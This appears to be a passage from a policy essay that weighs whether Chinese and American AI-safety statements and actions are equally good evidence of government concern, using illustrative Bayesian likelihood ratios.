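TC260's warnings describe no accident at a Chinese company, so publishing them did not expose any Chinese official to blame. The Chinese state's tendency to hide bad news therefore doesn't make the warnings stronger evidence of concern than similar ones from an American committee.

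The *Foreign Affairs* essay also dates from May 2023, before the first edition of TC260's Framework. The serious AI break-ins that became public in 2026 came from American laboratories, but they don't refute the essay's theory, under which outsiders would hear about American accidents and not Chinese ones. Drexel and Kelley also acknowledged that the United States faced "a high risk of costly failures" as the leading developer. Their account of how democracies learn has had only partial support so far. American anxiety rose after the break-ins and Trump sounded more open to safeguards by November, but Congress had still not made any compulsory.

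### Does control make Chinese evidence more reliable?

People who give more weight to Chinese evidence often cite the continuity of China's leadership, which makes a Chinese statement from 2025 a better guide to Chinese policy in 2026 than an American statement from 2024 is to American policy. But continuity preserves indifference as well as worry, so it doesn't show whether Xi was worried to begin with. The Chinese government also changes course without elections. Drexel and Kelley describe how He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, received praise in China in 2018 until foreign outrage led the government to turn against him.

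A better reason to read Chinese guidance as a sign of worry is that it tends to become binding rules. A committee that wasn't worried would be more careful about what it wrote, since someone might have to obey it later. But the most important evidence is still thin, because the mandatory standard on agents is unfinished and the emergency system lacks much of its prevention and warning capacity.

The state's power to enforce is the weakest of the three reasons, and it can count against Beijing. If a government has power over companies but doesn't use it against a danger, outsiders have some reason to think it isn't very worried. The CAC, for example, has not publicly added weapons questions to its launch tests. Suppose that 50 per cent of worried governments with Beijing's powers would not have done this by now, and 90 per cent of unworried ones. The omission has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷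 90, or about 0.56, which lowers a 50 per cent probability of worry to 36 per cent.

A comparable American test would need an act of Congress, so its absence is weaker evidence that the government is unworried. If, for illustration, 20 per cent of worried administrations and 5 per cent of unworried ones would have obtained such a law, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.84. That lowers the probability that the administration is worried only from 50 to 46 per cent. But this reasoning does not apply to Biden's reporting duty, which Trump could have kept without Congress.

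### Two doubts about Washington, put to Beijing

The consistency rule also applies to critics who doubt the American government. One of their reasons is that companies write the policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the new president in a 2025 advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. Kulacki writes that Trump won the technology industry's money and support by promising to leave it alone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the summits with Xi in May and September, according to The Straits Times.

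Stated neutrally, the doubt is that people who profit from AI shape what the government does about its dangers. In China, for example, the ten companies that signed the pledge and contributed to the CAC's standard fit this description. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI also took part in the talks on export controls, and the draft that followed promised easier treatment for open-source models. Graylin adds that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that local and central governments want shares in startups. A government loses money when it restrains a developer it partly owns.

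Chinese companies can lobby, but they can't fund an opponent of Xi's or win a lawsuit that embarrasses him, so they probably have less influence over safety policy than American companies do. The doubt about industry interests is therefore somewhat weaker for Beijing, but it still applies because the Chinese state has its own interests in the industry, regardless of lobbying.

Industry influence can also strengthen evidence of worry. If Trump depends on technology companies, his administration's suspension of Anthropic's models in June is more surprising and informative than it would be from a president who didn't. But Vance has argued that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. If so, an American safety rule might reflect what the biggest companies wanted, and analysts would have to check who benefits from each one.

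The other doubt about Washington is that its policy changes with each president, so one person can reverse what the government says about AI risk. This also describes China quite well. Xi could stop mentioning loss of control of AI in his speeches without an election or a legislative vote, and foreigners might notice only when officials stopped using the phrase. Unlike the United States, China has no known date at which a reversal becomes likely.

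Each new American administration also has to decide what to keep from the last one, and those decisions help show which risks its officials take seriously. The Trump administration kept the testing office and the plan to screen synthetic DNA, although it had strong political reasons to discard Biden's work. That is good evidence that its officials worry about engineered pathogens. Chinese officials who repeat Xi's phrases year after year don't have to make such a choice, so their consistency doesn't provide the same evidence.

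### Two separate mistakes

Kelley doubted Chinese statements because China's conduct at home did not match them. By 2026 that reason also applied to the American government, whose plan warned of pathogens but whose executive orders dealt with ideology, construction and exports. Analysts who still apply it only to China are making a mistake, because they discount one government's evidence for a reason that also applies to the other's.

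Equal evidence also doesn't show that both governments are worried. MIRI describes its collection of Chinese statements as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate", and according to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, Chinese and American experts have kept talking seriously about AI risks in unofficial dialogues. Both suggest that talks are possible. But a government may want to coordinate on AI for prestige, trade or stable relations, and experts can be worried when the people they advise are not.

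Even if the evidence of worry is equally strong for both governments, an outsider may still have reason to think that each is probably not worried. Suppose the outsider begins with a 25 per cent probability that each government is worried, and all the evidence for each, fairly weighed, has a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds for each rise from 1:3 to 1.5:3, a probability of 33 per cent.
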